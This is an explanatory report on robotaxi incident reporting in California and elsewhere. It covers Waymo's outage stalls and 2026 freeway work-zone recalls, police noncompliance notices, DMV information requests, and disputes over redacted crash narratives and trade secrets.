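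On January 30, almost six weeks after the outage, Waymo voluntarily disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It said these cars had made the 1,593 long stops, and that more than 96% of the stops had ended without anyone having to retrieve the car.

These figures showed a much larger problem than the 42 separate incidents the city had identified. Waymo had almost two long stops for every car in the area.

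The city still did not know how long the stops lasted, or how many were near fire stations or on transit routes. The taxi drivers' group also wanted to know how many requests for confirmation the cars had made and how long the remote staff had taken to answer. Its members compete with Waymo for passengers, but the questions are good ones, because without those figures nobody outside the company can judge whether it had enough staff for an emergency.

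The CPUC, the state agency that regulates passenger service, should have received much of this information soon afterwards, including the locations of the stalls, because Waymo's report for the last quarter of 2025 was due on February 1. Two weeks later, the SFMTA complained that the city had no access to the details because Waymo had claimed confidentiality. City departments therefore had to plan around the stalls without a right to know where they had occurred.

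San Francisco asked the CPUC to work with the DMV to make companies write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and give cities data on stoppages on request. The city argued that this cooperation should be mandatory because companies cooperate best when they are waiting for a permit. Waymo made its disclosure two days after it applied to expand its California service. The timing probably reflects a filing deadline, since other parties filed comments on the same day, but the application gave Waymo an unusually good reason to cooperate.

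California has since addressed the hotline problem. Since July 1, 2026, robotaxi companies have had to certify to the California DMV that they answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds whenever their cars are on the road. The person who answers must know the situation around the car. Cities can check the response times themselves, because their dispatchers can record how long they wait.

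### What city records miss

The city found 42 incidents in the ten hours from 2 p.m. to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The increase is good evidence that the outage caused serious trouble, but neither number is a full count.

Most of the reports came from the public. People reported 32 incidents through 311, the city's non-emergency line, and seven through 911. Fire department leaders reported three, and operators on Muni, the city's transit system, also reported three. These add up to 45, so some incidents were probably reported through more than one channel.

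The city excluded complaints without a specific location and counted several calls about the same incident as one. It also left out many incidents that appeared only in the press or on social media.

City workers had more urgent work than filling in forms about robotaxis. Seven of the 42 incidents involved a Waymo blocking a Muni vehicle, and one Muni vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency's controllers said they had heard about more cases than the written records show. First responders documented moving at least four robotaxis, and the city thinks they moved more.

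City records are biased because the worse the emergency, the less time witnesses have to record what the cars did. The records are also likely to miss a car that stalls on an empty street at 3 a.m., though that matters less because the car probably blocks nobody.

Other biases could inflate the count. A driver stuck at a dark intersection may blame the Waymo in front even when the whole street is jammed. The SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the outage itself.

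Waymo can count stops accurately, but the count doesn't show whether anyone suffered because of them. When an ambulance arrives late, the city knows about the delay but not how many other cars stalled nearby. Matching the city's records with Waymo's by time and place would show which stops caused trouble and what they had in common. San Francisco has offered to review the data with Waymo, which told the CPUC that experts must examine stoppage events individually to judge them.

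California's reporting rules do not apply in Phoenix or Austin, so local witnesses are probably even more important there.

### Can anyone compare the numbers fairly?

Waymo and the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told the California Public Utilities Commission in 2024 that data on routine driving could mislead the public. They wanted companies to report only events that affected passenger safety or the vehicles' performance. The commission called the concern premature, since it could decide later how much to publish and in what form.

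The companies have a point about raw totals, which depend on fleet size just as crash counts do. They also count a stop on a quiet side street the same as one outside a fire station. City records also don't include mileage. Comparing six incidents one Saturday with 42 the next is meaningful if roughly the same number of cars were operating, but an increase in complaints over several years might just reflect a larger fleet.

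None of this justifies collecting less information. If reports include each stop's duration, location and outcome, staff can set aside the harmless stops. If companies decide which events matter before they report, regulators cannot check those decisions.

Companies can also fairly object that many outside reports are unverified. The taxi drivers' filing repeats social media posts claiming that some Waymos drove through dark intersections without stopping during the outage. The posts might be accurate, but they are weak evidence on their own. Waymo's recordings could show whether the cars stopped. The DMV can now demand information from a company after a credible public report, including one posted online.

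### Notices from the police

Since July 1, 2026, California police have had a formal way to report bad driving by driverless cars. An officer who sees an apparent traffic violation can issue a Notice of AV Noncompliance to the company. The DMV approved the rules for these notices on April 28, basing them partly on the state law Assembly Bill 1777, as Zhou (2026) reports in *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

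The officer confirms that the driving system was engaged and records the alleged violation, the date, time and location, and the car's license plate. The notice can cover an illegal turn or a failure to yield, even if the car caused no damage and never stopped. This fills a gap in California's other rules, which focus on crashes and stalls.

If the officer stops the car, they leave the notice with the registration and insurance documents or hand it to a company representative at the scene. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer does not stop the car, they have 72 hours to send copies to both the company and the DMV.

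Officers can request a priority review if the car's driving "presented a clear or potential danger or risk of injury to others". The company then has 24 hours to send the notice to the DMV. This deadline is much shorter than the CPUC's quarterly reporting cycle, and shorter than the five days NHTSA allows for reporting serious crashes.

However, the deadline may be looser than it looks. An earlier draft counted the hours from when the officer issued the notice. Companies objected that a notice might take days to reach them, for instance by mail, and the California DMV changed the starting point to when the company receives it. That is fair for mailed notices, but the rule doesn't specify when a company "receives" a notice that an officer leaves in an empty car. If the clock starts only when an employee finds it, a company could gain time by checking its cars less often.

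Oddly, the police send the DMV a copy of the notice only when the officer does not stop the car. After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to forward the notice. To find out whether companies are forwarding every notice, the DMV would have to compare their submissions with police records. Requiring officers to send the DMV a copy in every case would be simpler.

A notice records what an officer saw, but not why the car behaved that way. To find out, the DMV can require the same kinds of recordings as it can after a collision. A company that thinks the officer was wrong can also use the recordings to show it, which answers much of the complaint about unverified reports.

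The number of notices will still depend on where police officers are and what they have time for. A department with a large traffic unit may issue many, while officers directing cars through intersections during a power outage may issue none. The DMV can divide the statewide total by the miles that companies report each quarter. But companies must report total miles for each vehicle, not for each city, so the DMV could not tell from those reports alone whether robotaxis break more traffic laws per mile in San Francisco than in Los Angeles.

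## Follow-up questions, recalls and the 2026 freeway construction-zone failures

California and the federal government can formally ask a company for more information when a police notice or a rider's video doesn't explain a failure. A recall also requires the company to give an account of the problem, with dates, even if nobody has asked for one. The best test of these tools so far is a fault that sent Waymo's cars into closed freeway work zones in April, May and November 2026.

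### California's two kinds of request

The state's quicker tool is the Preliminary Information Notice, a demand that a company give specific facts about an incident. Under its 2026 rules, the California DMV can send one for several reasons, such as a traffic violation, driving outside the approved conditions, or a credible report from the public, which can be a phone video posted on social media.

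The DMV can ask for recordings, the exact location, the software version, the causes of the incident and what the company has done about it. It can also ask the company to identify every incident of the same type. That may be the most valuable request, because someone with one video can't tell whether it shows the only case or one of ten.

A Request for Information is similar but more detailed. It calls for a full description of the incident and all the factors that contributed to it, and the DMV can use it to demand records. The department would presumably send a notice before a request, though the rules don't require that order.

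The California DMV relied on this power when it decided how much companies must disclose in advance. It had proposed that makers of heavy driverless trucks list every route and local road they would use, but dropped the idea after companies objected. Its statement of reasons cited the Request for Information as one of the controls it would still have after issuing a permit. Dropping the proposed requirement is sensible if companies answer these requests quickly and fully, so the rules on how they must answer matter a lot.

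### "Good faith" and "reasonable time"

A company must make "a good faith effort to respond" to either kind of request within "a reasonable time", which depends on the issue and the scope of the questions. If the DMV believes there may be an imminent hazard, it can set a shorter deadline for responding to a notice, but only for information that is "reasonably available". The rule on Requests for Information has no such provision.

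An earlier draft gave companies 24 hours to answer a notice. In *California DMV Draft Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, called this deadline "extremely difficult" to meet because an answer might need work from dozens of staff around the world.

The group had a point about some questions. A company can find the video of a known incident in minutes, but it may need weeks to work out why its software behaved as it did. If the DMV required companies to explain the cause within a day, they would often have to guess.

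But the final rule also dropped the deadline for the easy questions. In 2023, Cruise handed over its crash video three days after the DMV's deadline. The DMV could again set a short deadline in a case like that, because the new rules make an exception for possible imminent hazards and list serious injuries as an example. They also list running a red light, so the exception is fairly broad. But the DMV has to suspect a hazard before it can use the exception, and it often sends a preliminary question to find out whether there is one.

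A better rule would give companies 24 hours to hand over existing recordings and basic facts, and longer to explain the cause.

The DMV can suspend a permit if a company fails to respond "in the time or manner specified". This suggests that the department can set a deadline regardless of what the company considers reasonable. The clause mistakenly refers to a "Preliminary Information Request" instead of a Notice, but a company probably couldn't use that error to avoid suspension, because another clause covers any breach of the deployment rules.

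### Federal investigations and recall filings

NHTSA sets a deadline for replying to its information requests. Its 2025 letter to Tesla about late crash reports allowed six weeks. If investigators suspect a defect, they can open a preliminary evaluation, then upgrade it to a more detailed engineering analysis. NHTSA can ask for a recall and, if the company refuses, order one, though most companies act before NHTSA issues an order.

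Under federal regulations, a company has five working days to report a safety defect after it determines that one exists. The report must include a chronology of the main events behind that decision. California requires a copy on the day the company files with NHTSA.

The chronology is often the only public evidence of when a problem began. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus on September 22, 2025, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and released new software on November 5. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the recall followed in December, more than two months after the event.

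Waymo acted faster the next spring. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car encountered an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20, 2026. The company reported a defect 11 days later, on May 1, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

The five-day limit starts only when a company decides there is a defect, so it did not determine either interval. The time a company can take to decide became important in another case, which Waymo's staff began reviewing on the day of the flood.

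### Six entries in Phoenix

Waymo began selling freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It had already carried employees and their guests on freeways for more than a year, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*.

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo car drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix. Five more did the same on April 19. Road crews had planned these closures, so Waymo could in principle have routed its cars around them.

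On April 20, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting about the six events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had taken steps to improve how it learned of closures and responded to them. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives these dates but does not state where the restrictions applied or when they ended. The American Bazaar describes them as limited to Phoenix.

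The cars had not hit anything or stalled, so the crash and stall reporting rules did not require Waymo to tell a regulator at this point. Waymo would have to file a recall report only if it decided that the software had a defect.

The American Bazaar reports that Waymo later said it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators", but Waymo did not say when or name any state. The company mentioned this alongside the pause it began in May, so it may not have been referring to the Phoenix events.

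### Seven entries in the Bay Area

On May 18, four weeks after the committee's first meeting, seven Waymos drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

The public learned of the problem from a passenger, Elliot Slade. He posted a video on May 19 and wrote that his car had sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it, according to SFist (2026). The Washington Times (2026) also identifies Slade as a passenger in one of the San Francisco area cars. If his account is right, some police officers also knew of the problem that night.

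Around May 21, Waymo announced a pause in freeway service in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It said it was working "recent technical learnings" into its software, and that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. It did not mention the seven cars or the six in Phoenix.

Slade's video was the kind of public report that can now justify a Preliminary Information Notice. The state had approved the new rules on April 28. Fredly reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* that some provisions took effect immediately and others later, so the DMV may already have had this power. It is not publicly known whether the DMV used it.

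SFist reports that a second video from Slade showed a remote operator taking over the car before the trouble began. Waymo's remote staff normally advise the car without driving it, so it isn't clear what the operator did. A notice could have helped clarify this. Waymo's record of the session would show whether a suggestion from the operator helped send the car into the work zone.

### What the recall revealed

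Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the matter on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on June 8 to issue a recall. The company reported the defect on June 12, within the federal deadline, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The earliest public version of the report is dated June 17. The recall covered 3,871 cars, all with Waymo's fifth-generation system and able to drive on freeways without a human driver.

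According to the report, the software in the May entries may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Better cone detection would do little for a car with the first problem. The report doesn't give the number of cars, out of the seven, that had each problem, and the form's separate field for the cause is blank in the public copies.

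It also doesn't show how many times this happened. The committee acted after considering the seven events "and other events", which the report does not describe, so the 13 known entries are a minimum.

Waymo's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, filed on July 2, described the remedy more fully. The new software was supposed to recognize freeway construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and allow more remote assistance if a car entered one.

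This remedy addresses both explanations, so Waymo may well have understood the problem better than its "and/or" wording suggests. But the amended report contains no test results, so an outsider could not judge from it whether the changes worked.

The required follow-up reports are unlikely to show whether the fix works. Waymo must send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones. Such reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful when thousands of owners have to bring their cars to a dealer. But Waymo owns every affected car and had updated all of them by June 29, so it could report that the recall was complete even if the software still failed.

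### The return to freeways

Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25, four days before it finished updating the fleet. Public freeway rides resumed on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). That was 71 days after the May restrictions. Riders had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval, and Waymo could still send an approved rider's car by another route.

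These limits affected who could ride more than where the cars could go. Waymo said it was resuming freeway driving across its service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall*. San Francisco and Los Angeles were due to follow Phoenix within days. Aguilar Prieto reports that by November Waymo's cars had also started using freeways in Austin, which was not among the four markets in the May pause.

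Waymo described the May pause as voluntary, so it could apparently decide when the fix was good enough. After the May 18 events, the DMV referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" without specifying who had imposed them. The DMV can immediately suspend cars whose driving system is under an open recall. It could also have asked for test results before the cars returned, but if it did, Waymo's answer did not prevent the failures that followed.

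### The November restriction

On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another appeared to try to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. These dates come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on November 17, places both incidents "last week", which would mean they happened a few days later.

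In its November 11 restriction, the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. The restriction applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so the company can't run driverless cars on freeways even for testing. It can still test with a trained specialist in the car.

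The order and Waymo's pause on freeway driving in its other markets both became public on November 17. It is unclear when the pause began. If it began that day, Waymo's driverless cars stayed on freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin for six days after California had identified an imminent hazard.

A Waymo spokesperson said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company also claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

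The numbers partly support Waymo. At more than 10,000 construction zones a day, its cars would have passed through about a million between the return of public freeway rides and November 5. But most of those zones were probably on ordinary streets, and a good overall crash record doesn't show that the cars are safe around people working on a freeway.

"Isolated" also poorly describes how the failures occurred. Five cars failed on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three at a single closure in November. The cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, the next to arrive may well do the same, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver's more likely. The time between the first car's entry and the company's reaction is therefore critical for a fleet, but Waymo has not published it for any of these dates.

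Waymo's November recall over closed freeway lanes was its second for this kind of failure in five months.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. The department gave no timetable. By early December there was no public sign that it had lifted the restriction.

### Who knew, and when

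The table gives the latest date by which each party must have known, unless the exact date is public.

| Event | Waymo | NHTSA | California DMV | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 11: one car enters a Phoenix work zone | By April 20 | By June 12 | Unknown; June 12 if Waymo sent the required copy on time | June 17 |
| April 19: five more in Phoenix | By April 20 | By June 12 | As above | June 17 |
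| May 18: seven cars in the Bay Area | By May 19 | By June 12 | As above | One car on May 19, from the rider's video; all seven on June 17 |
| June 8: Waymo decides on a recall | June 8 | June 12 | As above | June 17 |
| June 25: freeway driving starts again | June 25 | By July 2 | Unknown | Public rides announced July 29 |
| November 5: three cars on Highway 101 | By November 11 | By the November recall | By November 11 | By November 17 |
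| November 6: traffic break on Highway 280 | By November 11 | Unknown | By November 11 | Before November 17, from a video |
| November 11: DMV restricts freeway driving | November 11 | Unknown | November 11 | November 17 |

Waymo says it notified regulators before it filed the recall, so NHTSA and the DMV may already have known of the problem. It is also unknown when Arizona's transportation department or the CPUC first heard of it.

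| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| First Phoenix entry | Waymo's committee begins its review | 9 |
| Start of the review | Bay Area entries | 28 |
| Start of the review | Recall report to NHTSA | 53 |
| First Phoenix entry | Public report of it | 67 |
| Bay Area entries | Recall report to NHTSA | 25 |
| Last car updated | Highway 101 entries | 129 |
| Highway 101 entries | DMV restriction | 6 |
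| DMV restriction | News of it | 6 |

The most important unknown is whether the California DMV heard about the failures in Phoenix before the same kind of failure happened on California freeways. The DMV's November statement mentioned the May events but not the April ones, which doesn't settle the question. Waymo, Arizona officials or NHTSA (if it knew) could have told the DMV, but no crash or stall reporting rule required them to. If nobody did, the DMV could not have sent a notice about the failures.

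Waymo's handling of the flood makes the 53 days harder to excuse. After one car encountered a flooded road, the company reported a defect in 11 days. By the same date in April, it knew of six work-zone entries and considered them serious enough to restrict freeway driving, yet it didn't report a defect until seven more cars had failed. It may have believed that better information about planned closures would solve the Phoenix problem. That hope would have been reasonable, but other states with Waymos on their freeways had an interest in knowing the company was relying on it.

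### Would an earlier warning have helped?

An earlier warning might not have prevented the Bay Area entries. In Phoenix the cars missed signs at closed ramps, but in May they drove between cones from an open lane into a closed one. Waymo had all the data from the first failure and still did not prevent the second. DMV staff with a short summary would probably not have done better, although they could have asked whether the new precautions covered lane closures as well as ramps.

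The lack of evidence about the remedy probably did more harm. By late June, NHTSA and the public knew about the 13 entries, and Waymo had four months before the Highway 101 incident to show that its software could handle a freeway closure. The DMV now wants that proof before driverless cars return to California's freeways. If the DMV had required it in July, Waymo might have found the remaining weakness on a test track or with a specialist at the wheel.

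Early notice would still be useful. Whenever a company restricts its own driverless service because of a safety problem, it could send a short notice within a day to every state where it runs the same software. It would not need to know the cause or decide whether the problem amounts to a defect. In this case, California would have learned what happened in Phoenix by April 21, almost four weeks before the Bay Area entries.

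Companies might hesitate to restrict service if doing so always alerted regulators. Waymo restricted freeway driving within a day of the April 19 and May 18 failures, and a reporting rule shouldn't discourage that, so the notice would have to be brief and carry no penalty for the restriction itself. Companies might still worry about publicity, but Waymo's pause in May made the news anyway, and a passenger's video showed the reason for it.

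## Trade secrets, redactions and public access to reports

A report that a company files with one agency may also interest the company's rivals, the press and the city where the failure happened. The agency that receives the report normally sees all of it. The public sees the report only after the company and the regulator have redacted (blacked out) the parts they consider private, and other public agencies often see no more than the public does.

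| Record | Regulator that receives it | Other public agencies | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal crash report | Everything | Public version, except that companies send full copies to the California DMV and CPUC | Most fields, but not those the company claims as confidential |
| California permit application | Everything | What the DMV or the company shares | On request, without trade secrets |
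| CPUC stoppage report | Everything | Public version | What the company has not claimed as confidential |
| DMV investigation file | Everything | What the DMV shares | Possibly nothing |

A company can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. If the company files the request properly, NHTSA keeps those parts confidential until its chief counsel rules on the request. Even a request that the chief counsel later refuses therefore keeps them secret for some months. NHTSA also removes personal information from every report, including the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

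### A Tesla crash with and without its narrative

For most of a year, Tesla was the only company to withhold the narrative of every robotaxi crash, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Each entry had the same notice about confidential business information in place of the narrative. The narratives of all 17 crashes, which happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, appeared in NHTSA's public data in May 2026.

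Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy on a site that tracks robotaxis, gives the full entry for one of the January crashes. With the narrative redacted, a reader would have had only the middle column:

| Question | Other fields | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| What did the car hit? | "Other Fixed Object", at 9 mph | A temporary barricade at a construction site |
| What was driving? | Automated driving system, "Verified Engaged" | A remote operator, who took over while the car was stopped |
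| Why did the operator take over? | No information | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation |
| Who was in the car? | Operator type "None" | The safety monitor, but no passengers |
| What was the damage? | Property damage, no reported injuries | Scrapes to the left front fender and tire |

A remote operator drove the car into the barricade, but without the narrative, most readers would conclude that Tesla's software had failed to avoid it. Tesla would fix a software failure by changing the software, and an operator's mistake by changing how its remote operators work. The operator field doesn't help readers tell which occurred, since its entry, "None", may be how the tracking site displays a blank.

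Even the full entry gives the city and the month but not the street or the day, so an Austin official who found a damaged barricade could not match it to this crash. The entry also doesn't explain why the operator failed to avoid the barricade.

Another remote operator had driven a Tesla over a curb and into a metal fence in July 2025, causing a minor injury. In February 2026, after both crashes, Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that using remote operators based in the United States helped "ensure reliability for safety-critical interventions". Both crash narratives were still hidden in the public data, so nobody else in the proceeding could have used them to question that claim.

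The redactions also hurt Tesla by hiding that another road user had hit a stationary Tesla in six of the 17 crashes. In five others, the software steered or reversed the car into something stationary, such as a trailer hitch or an electrical pole. Readers who saw only the published total could not distinguish between these crashes.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

Publishing the robotaxi narratives was apparently Tesla's choice, since a federal judge had recently accepted its argument for keeping similar ones secret. The Washington Post had sued NHTSA under the Freedom of Information Act for data on crashes involving driver assistance systems. The Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. On March 25, 2026, the judge ruled that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives and software versions, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026).

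The judge considered how Tesla itself usually treats such information, so it mattered little whether other companies published theirs. NHTSA had also routinely granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, which gave the company reason to rely on confidentiality. Under this reasoning, a company that always asks for confidentiality and usually gets it builds a stronger legal claim to it.

Tesla won only in part. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the judge could not conclude that releasing Tesla's operational design domain data would cause harm. The judge also found that NHTSA had not justified its redactions of other manufacturers' information. The judge thought the privacy interest in exact crash locations was slight but wanted more evidence before deciding.

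Companies report robotaxi crashes on the same federal form, so another robotaxi company could probably use Tesla's argument. Tesla itself might now find it harder to claim that it customarily keeps its robotaxi narratives private.

### Waymo's permit file

Waymo went to court to stop the California DMV from releasing the company's records. In October 2021, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested its application for a deployment permit. The department let Waymo redact what it considered trade secrets. Techwire reported that major portions of the resulting package were blacked out, including some of the DMV's own questions.

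The requester objected. On January 20, 2022, Waymo agreed to release some of the redacted material, but the DMV said it would release the rest too unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued the next day.

The disputed passages covered how Waymo's cars carry out basic driving tasks and how they interact with support staff. In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), a Sacramento County Superior Court judge granted a preliminary injunction barring their release. California law protects a trade secret unless secrecy would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice, and the judge had no evidence of either.

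The DMV did not oppose Waymo's request for an injunction, and the requester, whose name is not public, never appeared in court. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) called that absence a key factor in the outcome. Because Waymo won unopposed, the ruling is weak support for the redactions themselves.

The interaction between the cars and support staff became a public concern in December 2025, when requests from cars overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance during the San Francisco power outage. The redacted passages may or may not have covered that risk, and outsiders can't easily argue that a passage matters to public safety without having read it.

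### Trip and stoppage locations

Trip records raise a stronger privacy concern, because a pickup point may be someone's home. Streetsblog SF (2020) reported that in 2020 the CPUC required companies with paid robotaxi service to publish quarterly data on the time, date and census tract (an area roughly the size of a neighborhood) of each trip. Companies can ask to redact the data, but the commission can refuse.

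The CPUC has spent much longer on the same question for Uber and Lyft. A 2020 ruling let the companies withhold exact coordinates but not census blocks, which in cities are often the size of a single street block. In December 2023, the CPUC stopped presuming that their trip data for 2014 to 2019 were confidential. The oldest records were then about nine years old.

A July 2025 proposal would have limited the public data to zip codes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025) objected that San Francisco has only 32 zip codes, the largest covering nearly five square miles, so nobody could work out which streets the cars were using. At least 19 Bay Area zip codes cross county lines, which makes even a county total hard to calculate.

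San Francisco wants to avoid a similar fight over robotaxis. In February 2026, the SFMTA asked the CPUC to adopt a "confidentiality matrix" that would settle in advance which data are presumed public. It also asked the commission to reject companies' confidentiality claims over stoppage events as soon as possible. The CPUC (2024) said when it announced its stoppage reports that the data "will inform public understanding" of how stoppages affect safety.

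Without those reports, the city can't check what Waymo tells the commission. Waymo said it knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand during the peak of the December outage. City records show at least four such incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight. Both figures could be right, since they cover different periods, but the city would need the times and locations of Waymo's stops to find out.

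Waymo has a reasonable concern that the total may include cars that could have continued without the remote help they received, which is a good reason to publish an explanation with the numbers. Privacy is a weaker objection here, because a stalled robotaxi is in plain view and has no driver to identify. If a car stalls outside a passenger's home, the commission could publish the nearest intersection instead of the exact position.

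The public can still learn a fair amount from the CPUC's quarterly data. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* calculates that Waymo had 7.1 collisions and 13 complaints per 100,000 trips in the last quarter of 2025, but it describes the data on severe injuries and deaths as "redaction-heavy". Platform Aeronaut's *Reported vehicle IDs* warns that public filings may omit trip details or entire tables while the commission reviews confidentiality claims. A company can therefore keep data from the public until the commission decides, even if its claim is unjustified.

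### The DMV's Cruise file

Regulators can also withhold records for their own reasons. On October 27, 2023, three days after the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits, Jason Koebler of the news site 404 Media asked the department for all recordings, emails and reports about the crash. In its November 17 reply, posted in *Cruise incident* (Koebler, 2023), the department said it had found relevant records but would not release any, because California law does not require agencies to disclose investigatory files compiled for licensing purposes.

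This exemption doesn't depend on a trade secret or a request from the company. The DMV's letter gave no date when the file might become available. It also described a law that does not require disclosure, which suggests the department could have chosen to release some records.

An agency has good reason to protect an unfinished investigation. Cruise and the DMV disagreed about what officials had seen in their video briefing, and publishing one witness's account could have influenced another's. That risk is much smaller for the crash recording, which both sides already had. The public eventually got the most detailed account from Cruise's law firm.

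The same issue came up after the power outage. At a CPUC conference in January 2026, a staff member of a union that represents gig workers called for public disclosure of investigations into Waymo incidents, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

### The case for secrecy

Tesla's main argument is that disclosure could help its competitors. It told the court in the Washington Post case that rivals could use the crash data to judge how well each version of its software worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), which covers its answers to NHTSA about eight crashes, adds that the material reveals what data its vehicles capture and how it investigates incidents.

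Those are fair reasons to protect sensor logs and design documents. They are much less convincing for withholding a few sentences about a car hitting a barricade, especially since Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility publish longer accounts. Software versions are a harder case because they could help rivals compare releases but also help safety researchers check whether an update had fixed a problem.

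Rivals use a company's disclosures against it. Two weeks after Waymo published figures on its stalled cars, Tesla told the CPUC that its cars had completed every ride during the outage. Tesla's cars had human drivers, so the comparison was hardly fair. The episode still shows why a company may not want to be the first to disclose a failure. If every company had to publish the same facts, none would be at a disadvantage for being open.

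Passenger privacy is a good reason to remove names and blur locations, but not to withhold a whole narrative, since the company or the regulator can remove the personal details before publishing it.

The last argument for confidentiality is that companies are more candid when only the regulator will read their reports. Courts use a version of it in freedom-of-information cases, where they consider whether disclosure would harm a company and so discourage others from giving the government similar information. The argument fits voluntary reports better than crash reports, which companies must file anyway. But a company could still write less in the narrative if its crash reports are public.

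No study seems to have tested whether confidentiality makes robotaxi companies more candid, and the individual cases give mixed evidence. Tesla plainly described remote operators driving into a fence and a barricade in narratives it was keeping secret at the time. When it published the January narrative, it said it had not materially changed the facts. But other companies wrote detailed narratives knowing that the public would read them, and Cruise failed to mention the dragging even in private briefings.

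Tesla's reporting may have improved after it made its crash narratives public. Electrek (2026) found that Tesla's report on a later crash in Houston was the first of 22 to list the operator as remote. Public attention to the earlier crashes may have prompted the change, or someone may have filled in the form more carefully.

### The case for openness

Outsiders can find mistakes that a regulator has missed. NHTSA reported that Tesla's Autosteer feature had reduced crashes. Salon (2019) reported that a researcher named Whitfield sued for the underlying data and concluded that the agency had used only a limited part of it. Whitfield said the full data suggested that the crash rate had risen after Tesla installed Autosteer.

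Outsiders make mistakes too, but if the data are public, the company and other researchers can challenge a bad analysis. If only the regulator has the data, its errors may go unnoticed.

Cities also need the data to plan for emergencies. A quarter of the 42 incidents the SFMTA identified during the outage involved more than one robotaxi. The agency wants to look for patterns and use them in disaster exercises. One example would be stalls near a robotaxi depot close to an important emergency facility.

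The CPUC could share stoppage reports with police, fire and transport departments without publishing them, if the departments agreed to keep them confidential. It would have to make sure that public records requests to the city didn't expose the data. This would probably be the quickest way to help San Francisco, since the city would not have to wait for the commission to decide what the public may see.

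Other companies could also learn from the reports. A competitor that read about Tesla's July 2025 fence crash could have checked how fast its own remote operators were allowed to drive near obstacles. The company that crashed may resent helping its rivals, but someone on the street may get hurt if a rival repeats the mistake.

### What companies publish by choice

Waymo publishes more than the law requires. It releases its mileage and compares its crash rates with estimates for human drivers, and its researchers have described their methods in journal papers. The mileage is especially useful for Phoenix and Austin, where outsiders would otherwise struggle to calculate crash rates.

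Waymo still chooses what to measure. Its claim of 95% fewer serious crashes depends on which crashes it counts as serious and which human drivers it uses for comparison. Experts can dispute those choices if Waymo explains them. But crash rates leave out failures that don't involve a crash, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

Citing its own safety report, Tesla told the CPUC that drivers using its supervised driving system were seven times less likely to have an accident. Because a human supervises that system, the figure reflects the driver and the software together and is poor evidence about a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) criticized "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety data.

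Waymo's voluntary figures on the San Francisco outage left out how long the stops lasted. A car that blocked a street for 50 minutes before driving away would count among the 96% that needed no retrieval, as would one that left after three minutes. The company had to report the durations to the CPUC anyway, so publishing a summary would have taken little extra work.

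## Penalties and the incentive to disclose

A company has good reason to report its failures if the consequences of hiding them are worse than those of admitting them. The best-documented test of this is Cruise, which was penalized in several ways for its incomplete accounts of the October 2023 crash.

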